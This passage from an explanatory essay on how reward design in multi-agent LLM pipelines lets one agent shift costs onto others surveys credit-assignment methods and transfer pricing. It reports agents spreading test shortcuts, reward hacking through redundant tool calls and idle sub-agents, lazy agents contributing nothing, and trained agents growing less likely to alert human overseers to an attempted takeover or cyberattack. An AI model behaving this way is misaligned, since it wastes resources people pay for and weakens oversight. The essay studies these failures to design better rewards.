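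These false rejections affect the spread as well as the coder's workload. A reviewer multiplies R by its acceptance rate for shortcuts divided by its acceptance rate for other passing code. If R is 2, a reviewer that accepts 10% of shortcuts and 90% of other passing code reduces it to about 0.2. A reviewer that accepts 10% of both leaves R at 2, because it removes honest examples at the same rate as shortcuts.

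The study covers three known shortcuts in short Python problems, and the researchers deliberately taught the original models about them. It therefore shows how readily such shortcuts spread once one agent has learned them, but not how often they arise in practice.

### Division of labour or incentives?

The sepsis result would be burden shifting if a hospital scored the whole team on its spending, since the teams saved money at the patients' expense. Treating all 100 patients costs $350,000 more than discharging them all and, if treatment always works, saves 28 lives, at $12,500 per life. Even if a life were worth only $1 million, discharging everyone would have a shift ratio of 80.

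Within the team, though, every agent worked towards the same goals and no stage had a local score to improve, so the comparison measures the effect of dividing the work but not the effect of scoring the parts separately. Hu and colleagues' study does include a reward, but only for the first agent. The later agents copied what they saw. When the researchers instructed one model to use a shortcut instead of training it to, the shortcut spread about as well as it did with training. An incentive can therefore start a problem that spreads to agents that don't share the incentive.

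To separate the two causes, researchers could run the sepsis task in four versions. Either one agent or nine would write the program, and they would work either towards the shared goals alone or for a separate score on each module, such as its test results minus the tokens used. The percentages of sepsis cases caught might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Shared goals | A score for each module |
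|---|---|---|
| One agent | 95% | 90% |
| Nine agents | 60% | 30% |

In this example, dividing the work causes a 35-point loss even without local scores. Adding local scores causes a loss of 5 points for a single agent and 30 for a team, so 25 points of the team's loss occur only when divided work and local scores are combined. Existing studies have measured only the cases in the left-hand column.

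All four versions would need the same model and total token budget, and every agent would need the full task description. Otherwise, a requirement lost in a handoff could look like diffusion of responsibility. The module scores would also need consequences, such as determining which prompts are kept for the next round, because an agent may ignore a score it only reads about. The researchers should record each agent's token use as well as the missed cases, so they can compare any local saving with the harm.

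Adding a safety lead to both teams would also test whether making someone responsible for safety is enough. If the lead restored safety under shared goals but not under module scores, the builder would have to change what the agents are scored on as well.

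## What agents learn from stage rewards and from team rewards

Most of the agents described so far got their goals only from a prompt. Training on a score has a stronger effect because it changes the model itself. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times. The trainer scores each attempt, subtracts the group's average score, and adjusts the model to make the choices from above-average attempts more often and those from below-average attempts less often.

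Suppose the drafter from the running example makes four attempts, using 1, 2, 4 and 8 thousand tokens. The table shows how strongly training would encourage (+) or discourage (−) each attempt under two scores:

| Drafter's tokens (thousands) | Scored on its own tokens | Scored on the batch's total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.75 | −5.75 |
| 2 | +1.75 | +1.25 |
| 4 | −0.25 | +3.25 |
| 8 | −4.25 | +1.25 |

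If the score counts only the drafter's tokens, training most encourages the attempt that leaves the checker with 16 defects and slightly discourages the attempt that is best for the batch.

### Rewards for parts of the work

A single score at the end of a long task gives an agent little information about which of its many choices helped. Trainers therefore often add rewards for parts of the work. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys these rewards and the main way an agent could exploit each. Five of them can shift costs as follows:

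| What earns the reward | What the agent may learn | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting a checklist for its own role | To produce work that passes but doesn't suit the next role | The next agent, in repairs |
| Each good step | To add steps that achieve nothing | The builder, in tokens |
| Each successful tool call | To make redundant calls or fake a success | The user, in waiting time, and any agent that relies on the fake result |
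| Messages that a judge rates highly | To write longer messages | Everyone who reads them |
| Working in parallel | To start sub-agents that do nothing useful | The builder, in tokens |

Like an unchecked document at work, a padded message wastes more effort the more readers it has. For tool calls, one remedy in the survey is to reward them only if the whole task succeeds. But if every call in a successful task still earns a bonus, the agent is still rewarded for redundant calls in that task.

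The evidence is stronger for some of these failures than for others. Zhang cites published reports of redundant tool calls, padded messages and idle sub-agents, but lists padded steps and mismatched roles only as risks. The survey does not establish how often trained agents do any of this. Zhang also suspects that each added reward gives agents something else to exploit, because methods with many rewards tended to report smaller gains over their own baselines. The methods used different benchmarks, so this remains a hypothesis.

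### Kimi's temporary bonuses

Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, can split a task among up to 100 sub-agents that work at the same time. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives the reward that Moonshot used to train the orchestrator, the agent that divides the work:

reward = task result + λ₁ × (bonus for starting sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished)

Moonshot added the λ₁ bonus because an orchestrator can settle into doing everything itself and never learn when parallel work would help. By itself, this bonus would reward starting many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly, so the λ₂ bonus rewards finished subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. In Moonshot's formula, the λ₁ bonus rewards starting sub-agents whether or not they save time, although Zhang describes it as a reward for genuine speed-up.

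An orchestrator could still collect both bonuses by handing out trivial subtasks that always finish. Suppose it solves 80% of tasks alone and 75% this way, and the bonuses add 0.2 to its reward. Handing out trivial subtasks then earns 0.95 on average and working alone earns 0.80, so training favours the worse method. Once the bonuses add less than the 0.05 lost by solving fewer tasks, training favours working alone again, so reducing them to zero limits the damage. Useful parallel work is still rewarded because it improves task results.

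However, removing the bonuses does not discourage habits that waste tokens without making the result worse. Moonshot limits how long a task may take, but it counts only "critical steps", which are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each group. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start ten sub-agents. One does the real work in 20 steps, and the other nine take five pointless steps each. Those nine raise the total from 21 steps to 66, but the task still uses only 21 critical steps. Moonshot's wider training recipe rewards using fewer tokens, which may discourage some of this waste.

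In Moonshot's training runs, parallel work and accuracy rose together. According to Kimi's announcement of the model, the swarm needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent to reach the same performance in broad web searches. This saves time, but not necessarily tokens. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. A habit of running many sub-agents, left over from the bonuses, could explain this result, but so could many other differences between the models. Moonshot has not published the schedule on which it reduced the bonuses, so outsiders can't easily check how much they mattered.

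### Sharing one reward

A trainer can give every agent the same reward for the team's result instead of rewarding parts of the work. Economists have long known that shared rewards can fail with people. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) considers a group whose members each choose how hard to work. Nobody can observe anyone else's effort, and pay can depend only on the joint output. "Moral hazard" means that people take less care when others bear part of the consequences.

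Let y be the value of the output, eᵢ the effort of member i, cᵢ(eᵢ) the private cost of that effort, and sᵢ(y) the member's pay. The group as a whole does best when one more unit of effort adds as much value as it costs:

∂y/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ)

Each member, however, compares the cost with the resulting increase in their own pay:

sᵢ′(y) × ∂y/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ)

The two conditions agree only if sᵢ′(y) = 1 for every member, so that each receives the full value of any extra output. But if the members divide the output exactly among themselves, their shares of an extra dollar add up to one dollar. Two or more members can't each receive all of it, so at least one has too little reason to work. Holmström's solution is to bring in an outsider who pays everyone well if the group reaches the efficient output and keeps some or all of the money otherwise.

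The drafter would face this problem if its reward were one nth of the batch's value, after subtracting the tokens used for checking, minus all of its own tokens. It would then minimise x + 16/(nx), where x is its own token use in thousands, which gives x = 4/√n. With two equal shares, the drafter uses about 2.8 thousand tokens and the batch uses 8.5 thousand, slightly above the minimum of 8 thousand. With 16 shares, the drafter uses 1 thousand and the batch uses 17 thousand, the same as when the builder scored the drafter only on its own tokens.

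In training, an AI agent's own effort usually doesn't reduce its reward. The trainer also doesn't have to divide a fixed sum, because every agent can receive the full team reward. Holmström's argument therefore applies in training only if the trainer gives each agent less than the full team reward and also subtracts a penalty for that agent's own effort. If the drafter's reward is the full value of the batch minus checking costs and the cost of its own tokens, it still chooses x = 4. The argument also applies to firms that pay to run their own agents and share the revenue from a joint product.

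If the reward leaves out tokens altogether, the drafter has the opposite incentive and will use as many as it can to remove defects.

A shared reward also does not show who contributed. If nine agents affect the result equally and independently, each agent's choices account for only a ninth of the variation in the reward. When the team succeeds, an agent that did nothing gets the same reward as the others. This noise should average out over enough attempts, but training may need many more of them. Moonshot avoided the problem by training only the orchestrator and leaving the sub-agents unchanged.

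### Lazy agents

Agents trained on a shared reward can stop contributing even when effort carries no penalty. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this in ReMA, a system where a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns working on mathematics problems. Both agents are the same model with different instructions, and every turn gets the same credit for the final answer.

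In one example, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner overlooked the repeated E and calculated 2,520. The reasoning agent sent back a blank message and later gave 2,520 as the final answer. It could have found the correct answer, 1,260, by checking the planner's work.

The researchers measured each agent's contribution by blocking the model's attention to one turn and recording how much its predictions for the next turn changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after, a difference of only three problems. Instructing the agents not to give trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%.

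Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to the training objective, which divides the adjustment for each turn by the number of turns in the conversation. Suppose two conversations start the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the shorter conversation and 1/4 in the longer one, so training more strongly reinforces the reply that led to the shorter conversation. Early in training, conversations with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter.

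This explanation is incomplete. The researchers write that short failures also receive a smaller penalty, but under their formula the penalty is larger, because it is divided by fewer turns. The bias towards short conversations therefore holds only among successful ones. Their experiments are better evidence than this explanation that the division matters.

Their remedy removes the division and adds two rewards. One is for turns that influence what follows, which they estimate by averaging over similar turns in different attempts, an idea borrowed from Shapley values. The other is for useful restarts. The reasoning agent may discard its earlier work, and it earns this reward if doing so makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks:

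| Parameters in the model | One agent, trained alone | ReMA pair | Pair with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

The original pair did worse than a single agent at every model size, and the repaired pair did better. The size of the gain is less certain. For the largest model, more than half of the repaired pair's 4.4-point lead over a single agent comes from two small tests, and the pair solved only three more problems on each. But the pair also gained 8.8 points on OlympiadBench, a larger test. In the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy on OlympiadBench fell by 7.0 points when the researchers removed the influence reward, 4.5 when they restored the division and 1.8 when they removed restarts.

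Zhang and colleagues also tried a process reward model, a separate model that scores each turn. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking. The cause may instead be their published formula, which adds the turn's score to a ratio comparing the new and old versions of the model, not to the reward. If they ran the formula as written, high scores could have stopped the model from learning from its successes.

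The failure is therefore weak evidence against scoring each turn. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) trains a pipeline of specialised agents on scores for each action. The scoring model also takes into account the context in which the agent acted, and the paper attributes the stability of training to this.

### Comparing the two rewards

To test whether stage rewards cause burden shifting, researchers would need to train the same pipeline once on stage rewards and once on a team reward. Long and colleagues' beer game experiment did not isolate the effect of the reward, because its shared-model version also pooled experience from every position.

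*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In one of its pipelines, three voters solve a problem separately and another agent chooses the final answer. Normally, all the agents received a reward when the final answer was correct, even voters whose own answers were wrong. For one model on mathematics problems, the researchers also tried rewarding each voter for its own answer.

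Under both rewards, the voters ended up less accurate than the same model trained alone, and the shared reward widened this gap late in training. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The voters' individual reward was also for correct answers, which the whole pipeline needs. The experiment therefore didn't test a score such as low token use, which one stage can improve at another's expense.

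In another of Zeng and colleagues' pipelines, a generator writes an answer and an evaluator can send it back. The two agents learned to work together from a shared reward. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the trained pair solved 57.6% of the mathematics problems, compared with 49.9% for a single agent trained alone. The evaluator learned to return unfinished answers, and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn. At this model size, a simple rule that returned every cut-off answer worked about as well as the trained evaluator. The reward counted only the final answer, so it did not penalize extra turns, which the builder would have to pay for.

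A shared reward can also train larger teams. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to play every role in teams of up to nine agents, without estimating what each agent contributed. A time limit gave the agents a reason to divide the work. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Agents also reviewed each other's work in more of the runs, up from 40% to 67%, although no agent received individual credit for reviewing.

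These results show that a shared reward doesn't always produce lazy agents, but they don't show that a team is the most efficient way to get a better answer. The trainers penalised teams that used fewer agents than allowed. When a single agent could use as many output tokens as a team, it achieved about four-fifths of the team's gain. The team's main advantage was reaching similar scores in about a third of the time.

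Even a reward for the whole team can leave out harm to people outside it. Zarov and colleagues tested whether their agents would take harmful actions or report problems to human overseers. The agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, both before and after training. But as training progressed, they became less likely to alert humans in two of the three scenarios, an attempted AI takeover and a cyberattack. The researchers suspect this happened because training didn't reward reports to people outside the team, but they have not yet tested that explanation.

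## Credit assignment: rewarding each agent for its effect on the whole

An agent rewarded for its own stage can gain by shifting burdens to other stages. When agents share a team reward, each gets little information about how much it contributed. Credit assignment tries to avoid both problems by estimating how much each agent or action contributed to a shared outcome. If a trainer can estimate how one agent's choice changed the result of the whole pipeline, including any burden on other stages, the trainer can reward the agent for that change.

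### The difference reward

One way to measure an agent's effect is to compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done something standard instead. Let G be the global objective, aᵢ the action of agent i, a₋ᵢ the actions of all the other agents, and dᵢ a fixed default action. The difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(dᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The second term does not contain aᵢ, so if agent i switches to another action while the others keep theirs, Dᵢ changes by exactly as much as G does. Any such switch that raises the agent's reward therefore also raises the global objective.

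For the drafter, G is the value of the finished batch minus x + 16/x thousand tokens. With a default of 1 thousand drafting tokens, which brings the total to 17 thousand, the difference reward is

D = 17 − (x + 16/x)

This is 0 at x = 1, 7 at x = 2, 9 at x = 4 and 7 again at x = 8, so the drafter now does best at x = 4, which is also best for the batch. A default of 8 thousand would lower every reward by 7 but leave their order unchanged.

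The calculation can go wrong because the checker reacts to the draft. Suppose the trainer works out the second term from the logs, changing the drafter's tokens to 1 thousand but leaving the checker's recorded 16/x as it was. The checker's cost then appears in both terms and cancels:

D = −(x + 16/x) + (1 + 16/x) = 1 − x

The drafter is again scored on its own tokens, and its best choice is x = 1. To prevent this, the trainer has to exclude from the second term everything the drafter's action influenced. The trainer can rerun the checker on the default draft, or remove both the drafter's and the checker's work from the second term.

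In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer (2011) define an agent's "effect set" as everything that a change in its action would alter. They set all of it to zero and subtract the resulting value of G from the actual value. They call the difference the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as if he had never been born. The zeroed state only has to be independent of what the agent did. It need not be a state that could really occur, so the trainer does not have to predict how the system would have developed without the agent.

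### Alignment and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer, who worked on this theory at NASA from the late 1990s, judge a reward by two criteria. The first is alignment, which they call factoredness. A system is factored if a change in one agent's action raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises G. A shared team reward meets this condition because every agent's reward is G.

Stage scores can be misaligned with G even when they add up to it, so a builder can't confirm alignment by checking that the dashboards add up. The drafter's tokens and the checker's tokens add up to the batch's total, yet a drafter that minimises its own tokens more than doubles that total.

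The second criterion, learnability, is how clearly an agent's own effect stands out from the noise other agents create. When nine agents each add an independent amount to G, most of the variation in a team reward comes from the other eight agents. In the difference reward, those eight amounts appear in both terms and cancel, so all the variation comes from the agent's own choices. In most pipelines the agents' contributions interact, so the cancellation is only partial.

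In practice a trainer can only estimate the effect set, and must trade off the two criteria. Leaving out something the agent affects weakens alignment, but including things it barely affects reintroduces noise. Wolpert and Tumer sometimes leave out minor effects on purpose, accepting slightly worse alignment for a clearer signal.

Alignment also covers only changes by one agent at a time. For example, the result might be worth 6 if a drafter and a checker both use an old file format, 10 if both use a new one, and 0 if they use different ones. Neither gains by switching alone, so even a perfectly aligned reward can leave them stuck with the old format.

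### Routers that minimise their own delay

Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on simulated computer networks. Each router chose a path for its packets, and the standard method picks the path that is best for those packets.

Suppose router X can send a packet through A at a cost of 5, or through B, which router Y is already using. B's cost is 2 per packet when it carries one packet and 4 per packet when it carries two. Choosing B instead of A lowers X's cost from 5 to 4 but raises Y's from 2 to 4, so the shift ratio is 2 and the total cost is 8 instead of 7. If X's default is to send nothing, the total without X is 2. X's difference reward is then −6 for choosing B and −5 for choosing A, so it chooses A.

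When every router minimises its own cost, adding capacity can raise the cost for everyone, an effect known as Braess' paradox. Wolpert and Tumer illustrate it with six drivers who split evenly between two highways, where each trip costs 83. A new road then connects the highways. It cuts the cost of a lone driver's trip from 61 to 31, but when six drivers each pick their own cheapest route, they crowd the same stretches and every trip costs 92.

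In the simulations, cost per packet was up to 32% higher with shortest-path routing than when routers learned from the wonderful life utility. The learning routers also avoided Braess' paradox almost every time. They had less information than the shortest-path routers, which had the recent load on every router, and had to estimate costs from experience. Their effect sets were also crude, since the second term for each decision removed all traffic going to the same destination at about the same time. The result suggests that a rough difference reward can be good enough.

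### COMA's average default

A fixed default may be something the agent would never do, which makes its result hard to estimate. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues introduced COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which replaces the single default with an average over the actions the agent might have taken:

credit = Q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Q(a′, a₋ᵢ)

Here πᵢ(a′) is the probability that the agent takes action a′, and Q is the expected team result, which a separate model called a critic learns to predict. If the drafter is equally likely to spend 1, 2, 4 or 8 thousand tokens, its credits match those in the earlier table for training on the batch's total tokens. The average does not depend on which amount the drafter picked, so the credits rank its choices in the same order as G.

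COMA suits agents that choose from a short list, such as the moves in a game. Chen, Sun and colleagues point out in *The Trace Is the State* (2026) that a language model's action is an entire message. A trainer can sample alternative messages but cannot list them all. It is also hard for a critic to tell good messages from bad ones. When Chen and colleagues trained a critic to rank alternative messages in a two-agent team, its rankings correlated at only 0.29 with rankings obtained by running each message through to the end many times.

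### Shapley values can reward burden shifting

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games. It considers every order in which the members could join a team and averages what each one adds on joining. Let v(1) and v(2) be the values that two agents produce alone, and v(12) the value they produce together. If agent 1 joins first, it adds v(1). If it joins second, it adds v(12) − v(2). Its Shapley value is the average:

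φ₁ = ½ [v(1) + v(12) − v(2)]

The two agents' values always add up to v(12), which is useful for dividing a fixed sum. But the formula also credits agent 1 for what it could do alone, even though the team never uses it alone.

Suppose agent 1 is a drafter with two ways of working. Under option A, it fills the draft with notes on where each fact came from. Nobody could use that draft without the checker, but the checked result is excellent. Under option B, it leaves out the notes and polishes the prose, so the draft is usable immediately but harder to check. With invented values, the rewards are:

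| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter alone, v(1) | 0 | 6 |
| Checker alone, v(2) | 2 | 2 |
| Both together, v(12) | 10 | 8 |
| Drafter's Shapley value | 4 | 6 |
| Checker's Shapley value | 6 | 2 |
| Drafter's difference reward | 8 | 6 |
| Checker's difference reward | 10 | 2 |

A drafter rewarded by its Shapley value prefers option B, under which it gains 2, the checker loses 4 and the team loses 2. The drafter receives half of any rise in v(1), its value alone, and bears half of any fall in v(12), the team's value. It therefore gains from a switch whenever v(1) rises by more than v(12) falls. The difference rewards here use "absent" as the default, so the drafter's is v(12) − v(2), which does not depend on v(1) and is higher under option A.

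Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, use Shapley values to divide one agent's reward among its successive actions, and prove that this does not change the agent's best policy. That agent collects all the shares, so it has no other agent to shift a burden to. The conflict in the table arises because each agent keeps only its own share.

The difference reward also has a drawback: the agents' rewards need not add up to the total. Under option A they come to 18 for a result worth 10. They can also fall short of the total. If two checkers catch the same defects, removing either one changes nothing, so both earn zero even if the team would fail without any checker. This matters little in training, because the trainer has no fixed sum to divide, but a firm that paid its divisions this way under option A would have to pay out 8 more than the result was worth.

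### Removing an agent and running the rest

For a team of language models, a trainer can estimate a difference reward by removing one agent's message and checking whether the team still succeeds. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents such a method, SHARP, for a planner that gives subtasks to workers with search and coding tools. In one example, the planner gave the correct answer, 92%, after reading a worker's report. With the report masked, it guessed 85%, so the worker's credit was 1, the score with its report minus the score without it.

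SHARP takes its name from the Shapley value but only ever removes one worker at a time, which makes it closer to a difference reward. For ten workers, a full Shapley calculation would need the results of 1,024 combinations, compared with ten extra runs for removing each worker once. A worker's total reward is

0.9 × team result + 0.9 × own credit + 0.1 × share of its tool calls that were valid

Adding the team result to the worker's credit preserves alignment, since both rise with G. The last term is a small stage reward that gives nothing to a worker that makes no tool calls, so a single valid but needless call can earn the worker up to 0.1.

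The planner's credit has a larger flaw. It is proportional to the average of the workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero, so a worker that ruins the answer lowers the planner's credit no more than one that does nothing. A planner that could have answered without help also earns no credit, because masking its workers makes no difference. This term rewards a planner for depending on its workers, however many tokens they use. The paper does not report planners learning to do this, and its trained team used fewer tokens per answer, about 8,300 instead of 9,100.

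Calculating the credits roughly doubled training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. Accuracy on MuSiQue, a test of questions that require several facts, rose from 47.0% to 50.8%, or seven or eight more correct answers out of 200. SHARP averaged 32.6% over four tests, compared with 30.8% for the best method that gave all the agents the same reward. The paper's headline improvement of 14% is relative to the average of four multi-agent baselines, one of which had no training.

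After training with SHARP, 13.0% of the calls to workers had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit. For the rest, removing the worker did not change whether the answer was right. Many of those calls were probably wasted, but in some the worker may have found a fact that another worker also found. Removing one worker at a time cannot distinguish these cases.

SHARP also keeps the other workers' recorded behaviour when it masks one of them. If a later worker built on the masked worker's report, some of the masked worker's influence remains in the second term. This is the same mistake as leaving the checker's recorded tokens unchanged, so the proof of alignment does not apply.

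### A thinker and a solver

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train two agents, a Thinker that writes some reasoning and a Solver that gives the final answer. To compute the Thinker's credit, their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer from the problem alone, then subtracts that score from the joint score. This takes one extra Solver answer per joint attempt.

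Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so Li and colleagues instead base its reward on its scores both with and without the Thinker. The score with the Thinker counts for more when the Thinker has been helpful in the past. The Solver can therefore earn part of its reward by getting better at answering without the Thinker, a task the pair never has to do.

The table compares CCPO with a shared reward on MATH-500 and on AMC23, a competition test with 40 problems:

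| Model | MATH-500, shared | MATH-500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

The gains on MATH-500 are consistent but small, between 5 and 11 problems out of 500, and each figure comes from one training run. With a different training algorithm, CCPO lowered another model's MATH-500 score from 87.0% to 84.4%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also gave CCPO more computation.

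The way Li and colleagues calculate the Thinker's credit gives another reason to doubt that it produced the gains. They draw each Solver-only answer independently of the Thinker's message and then compare the four attempts at a problem with one another. Suppose all four joint attempts are right, but two of the four Solver-only answers are wrong. The Thinker's credits are then 0, 0, 1 and 1. Training favours the last two messages, even though all four led to a correct answer and the Solver-only runs used none of them.

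Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the Solver-only score can reduce noise compared with subtracting nothing. But their training algorithm already subtracts the average result for each problem, so also subtracting an independent Solver-only score mostly adds noise. The gains may instead have come from the Solver's unusual reward or from chance.

### What removal measures

Removing an agent also changes how the others behave. Suppose a checker that receives no draft writes the documents itself, using 30 thousand tokens. The drafter's credit is then 30 − 17 = 13 at x = 1 and 30 − 8 = 22 at x = 4. The credit is correctly higher at x = 4, but 13 looks like a good score for a choice that more than doubles the batch's token use.

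Chen and colleagues analyse this bias, which arises because removing an agent measures the value of having it there at all, while a trainer needs to know whether its message was better than the others it could have written. They show that the error is the same for every message the agent might have written at that point, and that more runs do not shrink it. The error therefore cancels when a trainer compares several drafts of the same document, but not when the trainer compares the drafter's credit with the checker's, because the error differs from stage to stage.

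To measure the error, Chen and colleagues removed the first agent's message from a three-agent chain on 150 mathematics problems. On the 52 problems where the choice of message appeared to matter most, removal moved the success rate up or down by an average of 20 percentage points, though some of that must be sampling noise. The increases and decreases nearly cancelled, leaving a mean change of 2 points. Credits can therefore be far off on individual tasks even when their average over many tasks looks almost unbiased.

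*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, makes the more general point that each default defines a different quantity. A builder deciding whether to keep the drafter should compare the pipeline with and without it. To decide how many tokens the drafter should use, the builder should compare one draft with another.

### Replacing one message and running the rest

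Chen and colleagues' own method, C3, resets a recorded run to the moment before an agent wrote its message, has the same agent write several alternatives, and runs the later agents to the end from each one. An alternative's credit is its average result minus the average result of the others. For the drafter, C3 would collect several drafts of the same batch, send each to the checker, and compare the total costs. The checker runs again on each draft, so its extra work counts against the draft that caused it.

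The credit is unbiased only if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts next. Later random events add noise but no bias, because the trainer can draw them again. Changes missing from the record are a more serious problem. If an agent has already sent an email or altered a database, restoring the text does not undo the action, and C3 does not guarantee unbiased credit.

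With four runs per alternative, C3 ranked messages almost as well as possible. Its rankings correlated at 0.69 with a reference based on 16 runs per alternative, and two such references correlated at 0.73 with each other.

C3 also used less compute than the methods it was compared with, because it repeats only the later part of a run. For each problem, Chen and colleagues had a Reasoner write two plans and an Actor answer each plan four times. This produces eight answers with 10 messages, while eight separate runs would take 16. In one comparison, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, a method that relies on a critic.

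The reported gain was much larger when messages had to be short. With a limit of 512 tokens per message, the pair trained with C3 solved 82.8% of MATH-500, compared with 74.5% for a shared score and 69.3% for MAPPO, averaged over five training runs. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained pair already solved 88.5%, and training with C3 raised this to 89.5%. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from learning to finish within 512 tokens.

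Assigning credit is harder in longer pipelines. Chen and colleagues split the runs from the same messages into two halves and compared the message rankings from each half. The rankings had a correlation of 0.64 for the first agent in a two-agent chain but 0.01 for the first agent in a ten-agent chain, where the credits were almost pure noise.

Their variance figures show why. In the ten-agent chain, the success rates of the first agent's alternative messages had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, while an average of four runs had a standard error of about 22 points. The error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it to 5 points would take about 65 runs per message. The first agent only restated the problem, and an agent with a more important job might be easier to assess. The first agent's messages might also have differed more clearly in how many tokens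 the later agents needed, but Chen and colleagues scored only the final answer.

### Costs missing from the objective

SHARP, CCPO and C3 all define success as a correct final answer, with no penalty for the tokens the agents use. In three of Li and colleagues' trained pairs, removing the Thinker lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points. The reward doesn't measure whether that difference justifies the tokens a second agent uses.

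Better credit assignment cannot correct such an omission. Let G be the objective the trainer measures and H a burden it leaves out, so the true objective is G − H. An agent with a perfect difference reward gains from any change that raises G, even if H rises by more. If the trainer leaves the checker's tokens out of G, the drafter's difference reward is 1 − x and its best choice is again x = 1. The pipeline then uses 17 thousand tokens in total.

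A smaller omission from G does less damage. In the earlier variation where the checker cannot detect half the defects, omitting only the harm to users from G raises the batch's true total from 8 thousand tokens to the equivalent of about 8.5 thousand.

G can also be wrong about the value of the result. *Who Deserves the Reward?* describes a worker that received negative credit on a question about which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker reported that formal parties did not yet exist, and the planner answered accordingly. With the report masked, the planner named the Democratic-Republicans, which the benchmark accepted as correct. Training on that credit would discourage the worker from giving accurate reports like this one.

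## Transfer prices: charging one stage for what it costs another

To calculate a difference reward, a trainer must be able to rerun the pipeline with one agent's work changed, whereas charging a price requires less. If the drafter pays for each defect it leaves, it can compare that charge with the cost of more drafting and decide for itself how careful to be. California's counties adjusted similarly once the state charged them for using its juvenile facilities. Firms do the same with transfer prices, the internal prices that one unit pays another for goods or services.

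### Hirshleifer's rule

*On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (Hirshleifer, 1956) gives the standard rule for setting a transfer price. The receiving division should pay the supplier's marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit, or the market price if the same goods trade in a competitive outside market.

Eden's *The Economics of Transfer Pricing* (2019) explains the reasoning with a firm that has a manufacturing division and a distributing division. The firm earns most when the cost of making and distributing one more unit equals the extra revenue from selling it. A distributor that pays the manufacturer's marginal cost for each unit faces that full cost, so it chooses the right quantity even if it cares only about its own profit.

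Suppose one division makes a part for 2 a unit. A selling division turns each part into a finished product at no further cost, and it can sell q units at a price of P = 10 − q. The firm's profit is

(10 − q)q − 2q = 8q − q²

The firm's profit is highest, at 16, when q = 4. If the selling division pays t for each part, it earns (10 − q − t)q and orders q = (10 − t)/2 parts. At t = 2 it orders 4, the quantity that maximizes the firm's profit.

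Now let the supplier set the price. Its profit is (t − 2)(10 − t)/2, which is highest at t = 6:

| | Transfer price of 2 | Transfer price of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 4 | 2 |
| Price to customers | 6 | 8 |
| Supplier's profit | 0 | 8 |
| Selling division's profit | 16 | 4 |
| Firm's profit | 16 | 12 |

The supplier gains 8 and the selling division loses 12, a shift ratio of 1.5. Economists call this double marginalization because the supplier adds a margin to its cost, and the selling division adds another to a price that already includes the first. *Negotiated versus Cost-Based Transfer Pricing* (Baldenius, Reichelstein and Sahay, 1999) proves that the quantity falls by exactly half whenever the buyer's marginal revenue is a straight line, as it is here. It falls by less than half if marginal revenue is a concave curve (bowed outwards) and by more than half if the curve bows inwards.

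At the efficient price of 2, the supplier shows no profit, and if it also pays rent, it shows a loss. The textbook section *5.9 Transfer Pricing* notes that a supplier in this position may ask for at least its average cost. This is a fair complaint about how the firm measures performance, but raising the price to make the supplier look better would also make the selling division order too little. And if head office closed the supplier for earning nothing, the firm could lose the whole 16.

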